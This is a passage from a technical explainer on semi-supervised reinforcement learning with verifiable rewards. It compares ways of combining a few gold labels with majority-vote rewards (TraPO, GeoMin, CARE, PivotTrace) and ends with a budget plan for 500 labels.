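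The experiment used more than one label, because the team ranked the candidate problems by first training on all 1,209 with their answers. The ranking may not have mattered much, since almost every problem they tried raised the MATH-500 score by 30 points or more, except for two that the model rarely solved. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single mathematics problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology.

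A few labels can therefore bring out abilities that a model already has, but votes can often do that without any labels. Buying more labels is worthwhile mainly if they prevent the damage from wrong votes.

### Mixing labels with votes

Semi-supervised RLVR uses rewards based on correct answers for labeled questions and label-free rewards for the rest, in the same training run. Simply combining the two kinds of reward helps little. In *TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 39.4% on six mathematics benchmarks after training on 1,000 labeled questions. Adding 3,000 unlabeled questions with an entropy reward raised the average by only 0.6 points.

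Their method, TraPO, uses the labeled questions to decide which votes to trust:

1. During a warm-up period, update the model only on labeled questions, but sample responses to the unlabeled ones too.
2. In each pass through the data, record a pass rate for every question. For a labeled question, this is the share of correct responses. For an unlabeled one, it is the share that match the majority answer.
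3. Compare each unlabeled question's sequence of pass rates with the average sequence for the labeled questions, using the cosine between them.
4. Train on the votes for the most similar questions, and add their sequences to the reference average.

Suppose the average pass rate on labeled questions over four passes is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Four unlabeled questions would compare as follows:

| Share of responses matching the majority | Cosine |
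|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 | 1.00 |

If training on labeled questions also makes the model's answers to an unlabeled question more consistent, the questions probably require similar skills. But the pass rate for an unlabeled question measures only agreement with the majority answer, so the last row would get a perfect cosine even if that answer were wrong. The warm-up reduces this risk because only labeled questions update the model during that period, so the model isn't yet trained on its own majority answers.

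With 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled questions, TraPO reached 42.6% accuracy, compared with 38.3% for the best label-free method, which used 45,000 questions. With 4,000 labeled and 12,000 unlabeled questions, TraPO beat training on 45,000 labeled questions on every benchmark. Training on just the 1,000 labeled questions also did better than training on 45,000 unlabeled ones, so it makes sense for a laboratory that can get 1,000 labels to try that first.

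### Checking votes against the model's activations

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *GeoMin* that 81.8% of the votes TraPO accepted were correct, but that it accepted only 12.3% of all correct votes. They attribute the low acceptance rate to pass rates on individual questions, which often fluctuate even when the vote is right.

GeoMin takes the model's hidden state at the last token of each response and scales it to length one, so that only its direction matters. For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on labeled questions, and GeoMin estimates which directions are typical of correct and incorrect responses. It describes each group with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is like a bell curve for directions.

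GeoMin then takes a majority vote on each unlabeled question and calculates

score = average of σ × (similarity to correct responses − similarity to incorrect responses)

where σ is +1 for a response that gives the majority answer and −1 for any other. In the eight-rollout example, the wrong answer 4 gets a high score if the five responses behind it resemble correct ones and the other three resemble incorrect ones. If the pattern is reversed, the score is low and GeoMin leaves the question out. It doesn't replace 4 with 13. A statistical model divides the scores into a high and a low group, and training uses the high group. Of the votes that GeoMin accepted, 89.5% were correct, and it accepted 88.5% of all the correct votes.

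The table shows average accuracy in percent for Qwen3-8B-Base on six mathematics benchmarks and three general ones.

| Training | Share of questions labeled | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.5 | 29.3 |
| Votes | 0% | 42.7 | 67.0 |
| Votes and labels | 10% | 43.2 | 67.8 |
| TraPO | 10% | 43.8 | 67.2 |
| GeoMin | 10% | 47.9 | 69.5 |
| Gold labels | 100% | 46.7 | 70.0 |

GeoMin's mathematics average was 44.2% with 1% of the questions labeled, 46.9% with 5% and 48.4% with 20%.

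GeoMin's lead over full labeling doesn't show that votes are better than labels, because GeoMin also triples the advantages on labeled questions whose correct and incorrect responses are hard to tell apart, and the fully labeled run didn't. Without the second stage, which is the one that uses votes, GeoMin scored 46.2% in mathematics. The labels and the extra weight on difficult cases therefore account for most of its improvement over voting, and the filtered votes added 1.7 points.

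### Choosing which answers to buy

TraPO and GeoMin start from a set of labeled questions that someone has already chosen. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang and colleagues choose the questions during training by estimating how much each label would change the update. Their measure, the corrective advantage gap, is the distance between the advantages from the gold label, Aᵢ, and those from the vote, Ãᵢ:

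gap = √Σ(Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²

If the vote is right, the gap is zero. In the eight-rollout example, the gap is 5.28, close to the maximum of 5.66 for eight rollouts.

Calculating the gap requires the gold label, so their method, CARE, has to predict it before buying the label. When the vote is wrong, the gap depends only on the size of the majority and the number of correct responses outside it. For a wrong majority of five out of eight, the possible values are:

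| Correct responses among the other three | Gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 5.28 |
| 3 | 5.66 |

If a classifier gives these four cases probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the expected gap is 4.22. Buying the label would be a waste in the first case because there is no correct response to reinforce. The label would only stop the wrong vote from affecting the update, and dropping the question does the same for free.

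After a warm-up, CARE handles a batch of 64 questions as follows, using the settings for the 4B and 8B models:

1. A classifier estimates the chance that each vote is right, from the model's activations, the response lengths and the division of the votes.
2. CARE keeps the votes for the 16 questions with the highest estimates, and multiplies their advantages by those estimates.
3. A second classifier predicts the gap for each of the other 48 questions.
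4. An annotator labels the 13 or so questions with the largest predicted gaps, which is 20% of the batch.
5. CARE drops the remaining 35 questions and trains on the rest. The new labels also train both classifiers.

Wang and colleagues trained on DAPO-17k and measured average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | No training | Votes | Votes and 20% random labels | CARE, 20% labels | All labels |
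|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi4-mini-instruct | 15.6 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Labeling a random 20% of the questions and voting on the rest was no better than voting on everything. Training on those labels alone worked better. Choosing which questions to label by their true gap helped, but the 4B model still reached only 35.0% when it also trained on all the remaining votes. CARE's advantage therefore comes from discarding unreliable votes as well as choosing good questions to label.

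The difference was much larger on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying. Voting lowered the 8B model's accuracy from 12.4% to 9.4%, while CARE raised it to 91.0%, close to the 92.7% reached with all labels.

The 20% limit on labels applies to each batch, and training on DAPO-17k passes through the data twice, so up to 40% of the questions could end up with labels. Choosing the best checkpoint also requires labels.

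A simpler approach is to choose which questions to label before training. *Smart Picks in the Dark* does this with PivotTrace, which uses the model's attention patterns to count how often its reasoning changes direction. The method discards questions with few changes, labels those with many and uses votes for the rest. With Qwen3-4B-Base, labeling 4,136 questions this way and voting on all the others gave an average score of 48.9% in mathematics, while labeling 8,272 random questions gave 47.7%. Also discarding the easiest 42% of the questions raised the average to 49.5%, compared with 49.2% for labeling every question.

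Training only on the chosen labels gave 47.6%, so the votes helped here even though nothing checked them individually. They probably helped because the labels had already replaced the least reliable votes.

### A business test with 500 labels

DE-Venus, which Yang and colleagues published in September 2026, runs several of these methods with the same training code. Its comparison on public benchmarks repeats GeoMin's results, except that full labeling scores 69.0% instead of 70.0% on the general benchmarks, which puts GeoMin ahead there too.

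The new evidence comes from a loan-approval task, in which the model predicts the range a customer's credit limit should fall in. Every method had the same 500 labeled examples, and all but the first also had 1,000 unlabeled ones. Scores are relative to training on the labeled examples alone.

| Training | Relative score |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 100 |
| Labels and votes | 97 |
| Labels and an entropy reward | 97 |
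| TraPO | 111 |
| GeoMin | 114 |

This supports filtering outside mathematics, but the paper gives neither the absolute scores nor a margin of error. TraPO, GeoMin, PivotTrace and DE-Venus come from overlapping teams at Zhejiang University and Ant Group. Results from CARE, which a different group developed, also favor filtering, but independent tests of the other four methods would be useful.

### How to spend 500 labels on 10,000 questions

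Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 questions and can buy correct answers to 500 of them. At $200 to $2,000 each, the answers would cost $100,000 to $1 million. The laboratory can use them as training rewards, to choose questions, or to detect collapse. It can use the same answers to choose questions and later to detect collapse, as long as the model never trains on them.

One reasonable plan is:

1. Have the model answer every question once, and rank the questions by uncertainty, for example with PivotTrace.
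2. Label 150 questions spaced evenly through the ranking. Sample several responses to each, and find the points in the ranking where accuracy falls below 70% and below 30%.
3. Discard the questions before the 70% point. In the proportions from *Smart Picks in the Dark*, this removes about 4,200 questions and leaves about 2,900 for voting and 2,900 that are too uncertain for it.
4. Spend the other 350 labels on the uncertain questions, and leave the rest of that group out.
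5. Train on the 350 labels first, then add the votes that pass a filter such as GeoMin's.
6. Keep the 150 labels out of training and use them as the labeled probe for detecting collapse.

| Use | Labels | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 350 | Small labeled sets beat much larger unlabeled ones, and gains continue as labels are added |
| Choosing questions | 150 | PivotTrace's cut-off points barely changed with 50 to 200 labels, but its main results used over 4,000 more for training |
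| Detecting collapse | The same 150 | Enough to show a collapse, but not a small loss |

No published experiment has tested this division. GeoMin gained 2.7 points when the labeled share rose from 1% to 5%. If its results carry over, keeping 150 labels out of training would lower accuracy by about one point, while an undetected collapse could reduce it to nearly zero.

The plan works best with an instruction-tuned model. For base models, *Smart Picks in the Dark* first used 512 labeled questions to teach the answer format, which is more than the plan's whole budget. Contest problems with free answers could be used to teach the format instead.

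Step 5 is the least certain part. The probe is too small to show whether the votes add a point or two, and in the loan test unfiltered votes did slightly worse than labels alone. If the laboratory has no tested filter for its subject, it should train on only the 350 labels.
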